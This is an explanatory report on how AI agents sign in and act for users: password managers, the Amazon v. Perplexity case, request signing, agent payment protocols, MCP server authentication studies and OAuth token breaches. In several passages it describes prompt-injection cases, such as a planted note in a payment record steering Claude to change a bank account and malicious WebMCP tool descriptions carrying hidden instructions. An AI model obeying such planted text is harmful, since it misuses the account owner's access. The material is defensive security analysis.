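| Agent Access, login returned as text | One approved login, including the password | The provider must keep that password safe |
| Agent Access, login passed to a program | Whatever the program prints | The provider needn't keep the password safe, provided the program doesn't print it |
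| HashiCorp's MCP server | Vault data the assistant retrieves | The provider must handle the data as its plan promises |

Whichever design the user picks, the model provider still receives what the agent reads after signing in, such as the Stripe revenue figures. When Google Password Manager signs in for Chrome's agent, the user trusts one company with the password manager, the browser and the model.

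### A hidden password and an open account

An agent that signs in without seeing the password can still do anything the login allows. The business owner approved a login so that Claude could read revenue figures. If the same login can issue refunds or change the bank account that receives payouts, Claude can do those things too. An attacker without the password could plant a note in a customer's payment record to try to get Claude to change the bank account.

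The approval prompt doesn't help much with this, because it shows which login Claude is requesting but can't show what Claude will do with the account. 1Password records each release in the login's usage history, but that record would look the same whether Claude read a chart or withdrew the entire balance. The identity provider's log in enterprise MCP also doesn't show what the agent did with its access.

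The risk is greater when an agent is signed in to several accounts, because a manipulated agent could carry information between them. SecurityBrief US reports that Claude can move through several signed-in websites in one task without asking the user to enter credentials at each.

The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* quotes CNET's password-manager specialist, Joe Supan, who would normally be very wary of giving an agent access to a password manager but thought the guardrails looked good. The article left open whether the design would withstand prompt injection. There is good reason to think it will prevent theft of the password in most cases, since the model doesn't have it, but 1Password doesn't claim that it will prevent misuse of the account.

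A stolen password usually does more lasting damage than a misused session. A session ends when the user signs out or the site's time limit runs out, and many sites let users sign out every device at once. A leaked password keeps working until the user changes it, and it may also work on other sites where the user has reused it. A second factor reduces the danger, but not every site requires one. A thief can also wait to use the password, since one that leaked into a log in July may still work in December.

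This is a sound reason to hide the password, but ending a session doesn't undo what happened in it. An agent can issue a refund or delete a record within seconds, before the owner notices anything wrong, and either may be permanent. The strength of the argument depends on the account. The password may well be the most valuable thing to steal from a newspaper subscription, particularly if the subscriber uses it elsewhere, but a few minutes of access to a payments account could do more harm than the loss of its password.

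Hiding the password can also give some protection after the agent has signed in. Some websites ask for the password again before a user changes the email address or adds a bank account. An agent that doesn't know the password has to ask 1Password to fill it in again, and if this produces a new prompt, the owner can refuse. But the extension keeps an approved login until the agent session ends, and 1Password doesn't say whether filling it in a second time requires a second approval.

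Browserbase treats limiting an agent's actions as separate from handling its passwords. When it announced its partnership with 1Password, Browserbase wrote that users would want oversight of a large transaction without constant prompts, and that it was still building the controls for this. Until those controls exist, the owner can set a firmer limit on the website itself if it allows more than one user per account. For example, the owner could create a second user who can only view reports, save that login in 1Password, and approve it for Claude instead of their own.

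## Websites and payment services: terms set by the receiving side

In the designs so far, the user and the agent's maker mostly decide what the agent may do on a website, and the website receives requests that look like an ordinary customer's. Some websites and payment companies think the user's permission isn't enough, because they bear part of the risk.

An online shop usually has to return the money when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment. Its fraud checks depend partly on how customers browse and type, which agents do differently. An agent comparing prices may also load far more pages than a person would. One view is that, for these reasons, the shop must at least know when an agent is acting and should be free to refuse it.

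The opposing view is that people may choose the software that acts for them, just as they use a browser or screen reader without asking a shop's permission. If the agent does only what the user could have done by hand, the shop seems to lose nothing it was entitled to keep. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports Perplexity's version of this argument, that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

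### Amazon's suit over Comet

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it would not authorize its AI products to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a *user-agent string* (a line of text that identifies a program to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. In its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Amazon sued in November.

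Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of trespassing and argued that using code "rather than a lockpick" made no difference. It also said Comet degraded the shopping pages Amazon tailors to each customer. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying, and replied that users' credentials stay on their own computers and that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads. Amazon has a commercial interest beyond security, since it is developing its own shopping agents, including Buy For Me, which lets people shop across other brands from inside Amazon's app.

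Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's servers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damages.

In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The order extended a principle from *Power Ventures*, an earlier case involving Facebook. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the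 User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the principle is that a platform can revoke a third party's access whatever its users have agreed to. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity in its legal dispute with Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined by Mozilla and others, argued that users operate the tool and that Perplexity doesn't access anything. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a legal brief that warned that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalism and research in the public interest.

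At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the facts could be seen as the user handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers, according to a wire story carried by Stockopedia. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026 the panel rejected that view and lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how the court traced a request. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, which the assistant carries out in the browser. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the court held that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with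 the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't be liable in Perplexity's place, because the law concerns access by a person.

The judges also noted that the CFAA is both a criminal and a civil law, so courts should read its ambiguities against liability. If Amazon had won, ordinary users could have been prosecuted for giving Perplexity access. Amazon's claim under California law failed for mostly the same reasons.

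The judges decided only what "access" means under these laws for this assistant, on the evidence before them. They did not establish a right to use an agent, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as declining to set up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

Someone who uses OpenAI's cloud browser gives much the same permission as someone who uses Comet, but the requests come from a remote computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents which don't go through the user's own computer carry more legal risk. Developers who therefore route agents through the user's computer will give up the protection of a remote browser that starts with no sign-ins.

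### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The injunction is no longer in effect, and the case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns which computers contacted Amazon's, because the August ruling depends on that.

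The ruling itself supports the contract argument. In a footnote, the judges wrote that the outcome doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. But those terms bind Amazon's customers, so a shopper who sends an agent may be the one in breach. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments beneath McCarthy's article, sees problems on both sides. If sites add more contractual barriers, people could get into serious legal trouble just by failing to check the terms of every site they visit. But he also says that Amazon made its wishes perfectly clear and that sites need some power to keep out hostile traffic. He expects sites to claim more of that power than they need.

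A site can also block an agent. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin reports that Amazon said Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, roughly what 1Password claims for its own design.

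By late November, Meta and Amazon were discussing an end to the block. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) names ads and search as the key issues. This suggests Amazon's objection is at least partly about who gets to show products to the shopper, which no security measure would settle.

A site can also ask automated programs to stay away by listing them in a public file called `robots.txt`. In 2025 Amazon added ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, to its file, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Such a listing isn't legally binding, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, and the program can ignore it. The file also relies on programs giving their real names.

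### Signing the agent's requests

Any program can copy another's user-agent string, so a shop that admits "ChatGPT-User" may also admit impostors. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers from Cloudflare and Google took to the internet standards body, the IETF, adds a signature that an impostor can't produce. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own domain.
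2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the website and includes a creation time, an expiry time and a label marking its purpose. The request also carries the address of the operator's published keys.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature and the times.
4. The website decides whether to let the agent in.

The signature covers the website's name, so a dishonest site can't collect signed requests and replay them at another site. This resembles audience binding for tokens. A short expiry and a single-use random value limit replay at the same site.

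Request signing is mainly designed to stop callers from lying about which agent they are. A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the operator's key. It doesn't identify the user, show that the user agreed to anything or reveal what the task is. The operator may also run its agents badly, so each site has to decide which operators to trust.

Web Bot Auth is still a set of drafts, but companies already use it. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, verifies signatures for its customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering Web Bot Auth in 2025 for the browsers it rents to agent developers, so that fewer websites would block their agents.

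The method suits those remote browsers better than Comet because an operator can guard a private key on its own servers, but a key included in every copy of a desktop browser would not stay secret for long. Perplexity could instead keep the key and sign each request remotely, but that would involve its servers more closely in the visit and might weaken its argument in court.

Signing also makes it easy for a site to refuse agents that identify themselves. If Perplexity had signed, Amazon could have used the signature to block its agent. An agent that poses as a person gets in until the site catches it. Operators therefore have a reason to sign only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, which a site that refuses every agent does not do.

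### Tools that a page offers

WebMCP takes a friendlier approach, letting website owners specify how they would like agents to act. For example, a shop's page can register a tool called `add_to_cart`, with a plain-language description, a list of the inputs it needs (such as product and size) and the function that adds the item. The browser makes the tool available to the agent. When the agent calls it, the shop's code runs in the open page, using the user's existing sign-in.

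When a website declares tools for agents, the agent doesn't have to guess what a button does. The site can also mark a tool as read-only, or ask the user to confirm before a tool finishes. Unlike an MCP scope, a declared tool doesn't limit what the agent can do. If a shop offers tools for searching and filling the cart but none for changing the delivery address, a browser agent can still open the settings page and type in a new one. A shop that wants to prevent this has to block the agent or require the password again.

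The specification discusses dishonest websites. A malicious page can hide instructions for the model in a tool's description or results, or describe a tool as showing the cart when it places the order. It can also ask for inputs it doesn't need, such as the user's age or income, and a helpful agent may supply them. The browser can't tell from a tool's description whether it is accurate. The read-only mark has the same weakness, because the site applies it to its own code.

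WebMCP is a draft from a World Wide Web Consortium community group, where engineers from Google and Microsoft work on it. Google put an early version into Chrome in February 2026 for developers to test. OpenAI's desktop app can use tools that websites provide through WebMCP.

### Buying shoes with a $120 limit

Payment services have gone furthest in limiting what an agent can do, probably because a payment has an amount, a recipient and a date that a computer can check. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published an open protocol called the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), and Google published another, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

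Suppose a user wants running shoes from a particular shop and will pay no more than $120, with the permission ending on Friday night. Under ACP the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent sends the shop the product and the delivery address. The shop replies with its own total, $95 for the shoes plus $15 for tax and delivery, or $110.
2. The user confirms the order in the AI application. The application sends the card details to the shop's payment provider, with an allowance that names the shop and this checkout, sets a maximum of $120 and expires on Friday night.
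3. The payment provider stores the card and returns a *delegated payment token* that stands for it.
4. The agent gives the token to the shop. The shop can still decline the order. If it accepts, it asks the payment provider to charge $110.

The provider allows the charge only if all three conditions hold:

`shop = named shop`

`amount ≤ $120`

`time ≤ Friday night`

A thief who copies the token can't spend it at another shop, and the shop can't charge $130. The shop could still charge $119 for the $110 order, because the token records only the maximum charge. Setting the maximum to exactly $110 would prevent this, but then the payment would fail if the delivery cost rose slightly.

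ACP's limits therefore protect against thieves and merchants who overcharge. The shop and the payment provider have to rely on the AI application's report that the user pressed the button, because the user doesn't sign anything. ACP authenticates the application to the shop, so the shop can confirm that the order came from the application but not what the user saw on the screen.

AP2 is meant to supply that missing evidence through *mandates*, which are signed statements of what somebody agreed to. In Google's first version, when the user is present, the shop signs the exact contents and price of the cart, and the user then signs the same cart with a key on their device. If the shop later charges $119 for a cart signed at $110, the signed cart is evidence of the agreed price. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which indicates that an agent was involved and whether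 the user was present.

If the user wants the agent to wait for a sale, the user won't be present to sign the cart, so they sign an *intent mandate* on Monday that includes the description of the shoes, the $120 limit and the expiry. When the price drops on Thursday, the agent presents the mandate and buys the shoes. A shop that doubts whether its shoes match the description can require the user to come back and confirm.

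AP2 is designed to handle more kinds of error and dishonesty than ACP. The agent may misunderstand the request or invent part of it, the shop may change the price, and the user may falsely deny having ordered anything. The agent doesn't handle the card details, which stay with a separate company such as a digital wallet provider. Participants still need to know whose signatures to accept, and Google expected them to start with lists of approved companies.

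The two designs leave the shop with different evidence:

| What the shop wants to know | ACP's payment token | AP2's mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Is the payment meant for this shop, and still valid? | Yes, because the payment provider checks | Yes, if the user's mandate names the shop |
| Is the total within the limit? | Yes, because the payment provider refuses a larger charge | Yes, by comparing the cart with what the user signed |
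| Did the user approve? | Only on the AI application's word | The user's device signed the cart or the intent |
| Are these the shoes the user wanted? | No | Only as far as the signed description settles it |

Neither protocol lets the shop find out why the agent chose these shoes. If a planted review leads the agent to pick an overpriced pair at $119, the payment still passes every check. A signature also shows only that somebody unlocked the user's device, not that they read the terms.

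The $120 limit doesn't cap the user's total spending either. An agent that obtains the same allowance at three shops can spend:

`3 × $120 = $360`

No shop can see the allowances given to the other two. Only the wallet, the bank or the AI application might be able to add up all three, so a user who meant to spend $120 in total would have to rely on one of them to do it.

Adoption of both protocols is uneven. ACP went into use immediately in ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature, which started with American sellers on Etsy. In March 2026 OpenAI moved away from the feature towards letting merchants use their own checkout pages. Stripe offers payment tokens of the same kind. AP2 started with more supporters, over 60 organizations including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, but endorsing a protocol doesn't mean a company already accepts payments through it.

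AP2's signed records should make disputes easier to investigate, but card network rules, the shop's returns policy and consumer law still determine who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Most of these were written for human buyers.

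## Do deployed MCP servers meet the specification's assumptions?

A payment provider can enforce a $120 limit for every shop it serves, but MCP has no equivalent enforcer. Thousands of developers write MCP servers independently, and each has to make the required checks or rely on other software that makes them. Several research groups have tested how often these checks happen.

### Servers that ask for nothing

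In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the open internet, for MCP's characteristic messages and headers, and found 28,715 candidate servers. A script then sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

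The live servers fell into three groups:

- 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.
- 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because MCP doesn't require authorization and most of the open servers in a random selection examined by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations. Some open servers may also be traps for attackers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report on an April 2026 scan, describes one that appeared to offer a company's production settings and API keys. None of the data looked genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was probably a trap or a made-up test.

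But one open server that Zhou and colleagues found held a real company's customer database. The company had intended the server for internal use and had mistakenly left out authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the exposure to the company. They don't say how many open servers they examined, so this case doesn't show how common such exposures are.

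Other scans produced different figures, partly because of how they chose servers. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned four times between 15 and 24 July 2026 and tested 414 servers, of which 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. But Padilla left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which are the most likely to use OAuth. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential, which is a more useful figure.

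Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. The disappearances also suggest that many of the servers are short-lived experiments, which would make them unrepresentative of the servers people connect to their mailboxes.

### What the OAuth test found

To test a server's OAuth flow from start to finish, Zhou and colleagues needed a client identifier. They therefore chose servers with dynamic registration, which lets a program obtain one automatically. This left 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication, 573 they couldn't test, and 7 that completed the approval without any action by the user:

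`1,118 − 387 − 32 − 573 − 7 = 119`

The researchers used Microsoft's code editor to connect to the remaining servers and recorded the traffic. Their software looked for nine types of flaw. Some were visible in the traffic, and others could be detected only by altering a request and seeing whether the server accepted it. The researchers checked all 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54. They used their own accounts and didn't take over anyone else's.

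All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the study counts 325 in total. The nine types fall into four categories:

| Category | What went wrong, with the number of servers | Servers with any flaw in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Anyone could register any return address (114); the server accepted an identifier that nobody had registered (12) | 115 (96.6%) |
| Clients that can't keep a secret | The server didn't insist on secure PKCE (81); the approval page didn't show the return address (72) | 102 (85.7%) |
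| Access to another company's service | PKCE protected the client's connection but not the onward one (12); outsiders could alter the record of where to send the code (7) | 18 (15.1%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The server accepted an unregistered return address (28); a code worked more than once (6); protection against forged requests was weak (3) | 34 (28.6%) |

The counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, ten more than the stated total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

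The registration flaw lets an attacker register their own return address. A user who follows the attacker's link and approves the request then gives the attacker access. PKCE doesn't prevent this, for the same reason as in the proxy attack. The user can still refuse, but 72 servers left the return address off the approval page, so their users were less likely to notice anything wrong. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

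If a server doesn't require PKCE, an attacker who steals an authorization code meant for a legitimate client may also be able to redeem it. The user wouldn't notice anything wrong, because the connection works with or without PKCE.

The 119 tested servers are 4.9% of the OAuth servers in the study and 1.5% of all the live ones. The 96.6% figure covers only servers that offered dynamic registration and were easy enough to test, so it can't be applied to MCP servers in general. Strict enterprise access controls kept the researchers out of 316 of the 573 untestable servers. Those 316 may well be better protected than the rest, though a company can restrict who reaches a server and still make OAuth mistakes. FOFA and Shodan may also miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many large sites.

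Zhou and colleagues assume that the MCP server is honest and the user's device is not compromised. Their results therefore don't cover an operator who misuses the tokens users send, which is one of the dangers that audience binding addresses. They also count hiding the return address as a flaw, warning that it could help a rogue program on the user's computer collect the code. But a computer running such a program would seem to be compromised already, contrary to their assumption.

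### Servers that don't check who is calling

An MCP server can complete the OAuth flow correctly and still let the wrong person use the access it obtains. Suppose an employee connects an MCP server to their company Slack account, and the server stores the access token and uses it for every later request. If the server doesn't check who sent each request, any program that can reach it can read and post messages as the employee, without stealing a password or token.

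Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this *caller identity confusion*. It makes the server a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The researchers looked for the problem in the code of 6,137 open-source server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software worked in three stages:

1. It found the point in the code where a request to use a tool leads to an action.
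2. It followed the code from there to anything sensitive, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service, and looked for an authorization check on the way.
3. If it found a check but couldn't tell whether the check applied to every request, it ran the server locally and tried the tool.

The study classed 2,846 projects (46.4%) as insecure. It found 1,279 with no authorization check, 242 that checked once and stored the result, and 1,639 that checked while running but relied on remembered approvals or applied the check inconsistently. Some projects fall into more than one group.

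The 46.4% may be an underestimate. The detailed results list 2,554 projects as secure, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 classified as neither secure nor insecure. Without those, the insecure share is 52.7%. In a trial on 100 projects, the software missed between 8% and 10% of authorization checks, depending on the language, and its false positive rate was between 4% and 5%.

There is no sign that more popular projects handle authorization more carefully. Of the classified projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, 65% were insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 or fewer. The popular group had only 66 projects, so the gap may not mean much.

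A project that this study classed as insecure isn't necessarily exploitable. Huang and colleagues tested no live services, and their threat model assumes an attacker can send requests to a server that a user has already authorized. Many MCP servers run locally and are called only by the application that started them, so there is no second caller to confuse with the first. The same code becomes dangerous when someone puts the server on a network or shares it among colleagues, which the developer may not have expected.

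Huang and colleagues examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found that 8 (9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The count covers only this one severe outcome, so the overall rate of exploitable flaws could be higher.

### Flaws in shared software

Most developers build servers and clients with a software kit that handles MCP's messages, so fewer people should need to understand the rules. But the kits have had authorization flaws of their own.

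The official Python kit had a flaw much like the one Huang and colleagues describe. An MCP *session* is a series of related messages between a client and a server, and the kit gives each session a random identifier. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the kit accepted any authenticated request that carried the right identifier, even one from a different client. An attacker would first have had to obtain the identifier, for instance from a log.

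Version 1.27.2 ties each session to the client that opened it. When a hosted AI application connects all its users through one OAuth client, one user could still send requests in another's session. To prevent this, the application's developers must make sure the kit also receives each user's identity.

The official MCP TypeScript SDK could send one client's data to another if a developer reused the same server object for several connections. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists version 1.26.0 as the fix.

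Other flaws match dangers that the maintainers' security guide describes. FastMCP, another Python kit, had the proxy problem in which a user's approval of one application lets in another. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) classes it as a confused deputy that could lead to account takeover, and Miggo's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* traces it to FastMCP's failure to check whether the user had approved the particular client. Version 2.13.0 fixed it. A security library for Spring AI, a kit for Java programmers, left out the required checks on addresses that a server supplies during discovery, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package*. The flaw affected only applications with dynamic registration switched on.

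Clients can leak credentials too. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes a flaw in the official Python kit's client software. The client followed a server's redirect to another site and could send an API key with the request, so a single misbehaving server could expose the key to a third party.

MCP's official tests miss some departures from the specification. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the specification with the code of both official kits and found 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript one. The kits' developers confirmed the gaps. Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's test suite, which mostly sends valid messages and so rarely tests whether a kit refuses invalid ones.

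Most of these gaps have little to do with access. Twenty-seven concern the form of messages, such as accepting a malformed web address. Only one, in the TypeScript kit, is a failure to enforce a mandatory authorization rule, and Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the kit's developers fix it. The study also shows how a kit's omissions spread. When the researchers sent malformed addresses to 32 public servers, including some from Google and Microsoft, during the opening exchange, all 32 accepted them. But 15 of the 21 servers that supported requests for data rejected a request with a malformed identifier, so some developers had evidently added their own checks.

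A fix in the specification also takes time to reach users. The July 2026 revision added the issuer check, but version 1.29.0 of the Python kit doesn't perform it, according to *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0*, a compatibility page from Zuplo, which sells software for managing MCP connections. That version complies with the November 2025 revision, which predates the check. Zuplo says most libraries still depend on this older line of the kit, which leaves their users without the check.

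### Immature software or too demanding a design

The optimistic explanation is that developers are still catching up. MCP's authorization rules changed quickly, and Zhou and colleagues think many developers built just enough to make connections work. In a Censys scan, 89.4% of servers reported the March 2025 version of the protocol and only 0.7% reported the November 2025 version. These figures probably overstate the lag, because a server selects a version in response to the one the client proposes. Censys believed the March version was the latest, and if its scanner proposed that version, newer servers may have selected it too.

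The effect of the July 2026 revision is still unknown. Padilla ran the last scan four days before its release, and Sun and colleagues had finished testing against the November 2025 rules by 10 July.

Experience with OAuth outside MCP makes the optimistic reading harder to accept. In 2022, ten years after OAuth 2.0 was published, Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested 100 established OAuth providers with years of practice. Zhou and colleagues report that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed, and that 43% of the providers that supported PKCE let an attacker weaken or avoid it. Because flaws are so common outside MCP, finding one in every MCP server isn't, by itself, strong evidence against MCP.

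The registration results are better evidence that the design requires too much of developers. Dynamic registration has to admit clients whose return addresses the server has never seen. Of 119 servers, 114 accept any address, which is hard to blame on careless developers. Zhou and colleagues recommend allowing only approved patterns of address, which would block many attackers but also some legitimate new clients. Metadata documents, which are replacing dynamic registration, still require somebody to decide which domains to trust.

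Developers seem to follow some of the rules. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 14,353 MCP servers, estimates that only 0.54% break the ban on forwarding a client's token to another service, after allowing for scanner errors. The rate may be low partly because many servers never contact an outside service and so have no reason to forward anything. A ban on one recognisable practice is also probably easier to follow than a requirement to keep track of users, clients and approvals across two OAuth connections. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 had to manage two such connections.

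A third possibility is that the hosting company matters more than the developer's skill. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers listed in two public directories. Smithery, an MCP hosting company, ran 56 of them behind its own OAuth gateway. Of those, 53 required authentication, none were open, and three failed to connect. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, 10 required authentication and seven were open.

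The sample is small, the paper dates its measurements to June 2025, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery. Sohail also recorded only whether a server required authentication and did not test for the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found. But the result fits the evidence from the software kits. Developers tend to keep the defaults their tools and hosts provide, so a secure default can protect many servers whose developers never studied OAuth.

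One drawback of relying on shared software is that a flaw in one gateway or kit affects everyone who uses it. Sohail points out another, that authentication also stops outsiders from inspecting a server's tools for hidden instructions. This was the case for 63 of the 76 servers. A company that wants to vet such a server before its staff connect has to get access first.

How servers handle PKCE could help decide between the two readings. A server needs only a fairly small change to refuse requests without PKCE, and doing so doesn't shut out any client that follows MCP's rules. Restricting return addresses takes a larger change and can shut out clients that follow the rules. If most servers still accept requests without PKCE after the main kits and hosts have made refusal the default, immaturity will no longer be a convincing explanation.

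## What happens when an approved application is compromised?

A server that performs every check in MCP's rules will still accept a valid bearer token from someone who stole it. The user's safety therefore depends partly on how well the approved application protects its tokens. In consent-based designs, the user judges an application once, on the approval page, and a standing grant can keep that approval in force for months. If an intruder breaks into the application's servers during that time, the user is not asked to approve the application again.

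In 2025 and 2026, intruders at two AI vendors took stored tokens and used them to enter the accounts of people who had approved the vendors' products. These were failures of OAuth grants and of the vendors' own security, not of MCP, which plays no part in the companies' descriptions of the incidents. Standing grants, which let an application keep its access without repeated approval, do have a practical use. An agent that works overnight is of little use if its owner has to approve it again every evening, and an application that deserved trust when it was approved usually still does six months later.

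### From an AI office suite to Vercel's customers

In June 2025 the AI company Context.ai released an office suite in which agents built documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and software for other companies, was not a customer. But according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this.

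The compromise probably began in February 2026, when malware that steals saved credentials infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock found Context.ai's work logins among the stolen records, and signs that the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. In March an intruder entered the servers Context.ai rented from AWS. Context.ai noticed, hired investigators, warned one customer, and shut down the servers and the office suite. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

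Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account and then reached internal systems. Those systems held the environment variables for customers' programs, which often include database passwords and API keys.

An OAuth token limited by scopes doesn't normally give control of the account. Neither company has explained how the attacker got from the token to control of the account, or published which scopes "Allow All" covered. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that Vercel hasn't disclosed how the attacker moved from the Google account into its internal systems. The attacker may have found credentials in the employee's mail or files, or used the Google account to sign in elsewhere.

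Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back later. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker read any of these variables, but the attacker did read unmarked ones belonging to what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers. Vercel then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of further accounts. It also checked the software packages it publishes for other developers, with help from GitHub and Microsoft, and found no tampering. Someone on a criminal forum claimed to have much more, including source code and about 580 employee records, but nobody has confirmed this. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, and new variables are now sensitive by default.

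Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure on 19 April. Its first analysis had put the start in June 2024 and suggested that secrets across the whole platform were exposed, but on 21 April it corrected the date and withdrew that suggestion. The attack may have done damage before the disclosure. One customer said that OpenAI warned them on 10 April about a leaked API key, and that the key existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single report, not as proof that Vercel knew of the attack by then.

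### One chat tool and 700 organizations

Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells for business websites. Customers connected it to their other software so that, for example, a conversation with a visitor could feed into their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. It could connect to 58 outside products, according to CyberScoop.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS servers and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain in its update how the intruder got into either system or why the tokens were there.

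Google's security researchers report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

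Attackers stole the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send credentials, but they sometimes include them when reporting a technical problem. The company found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

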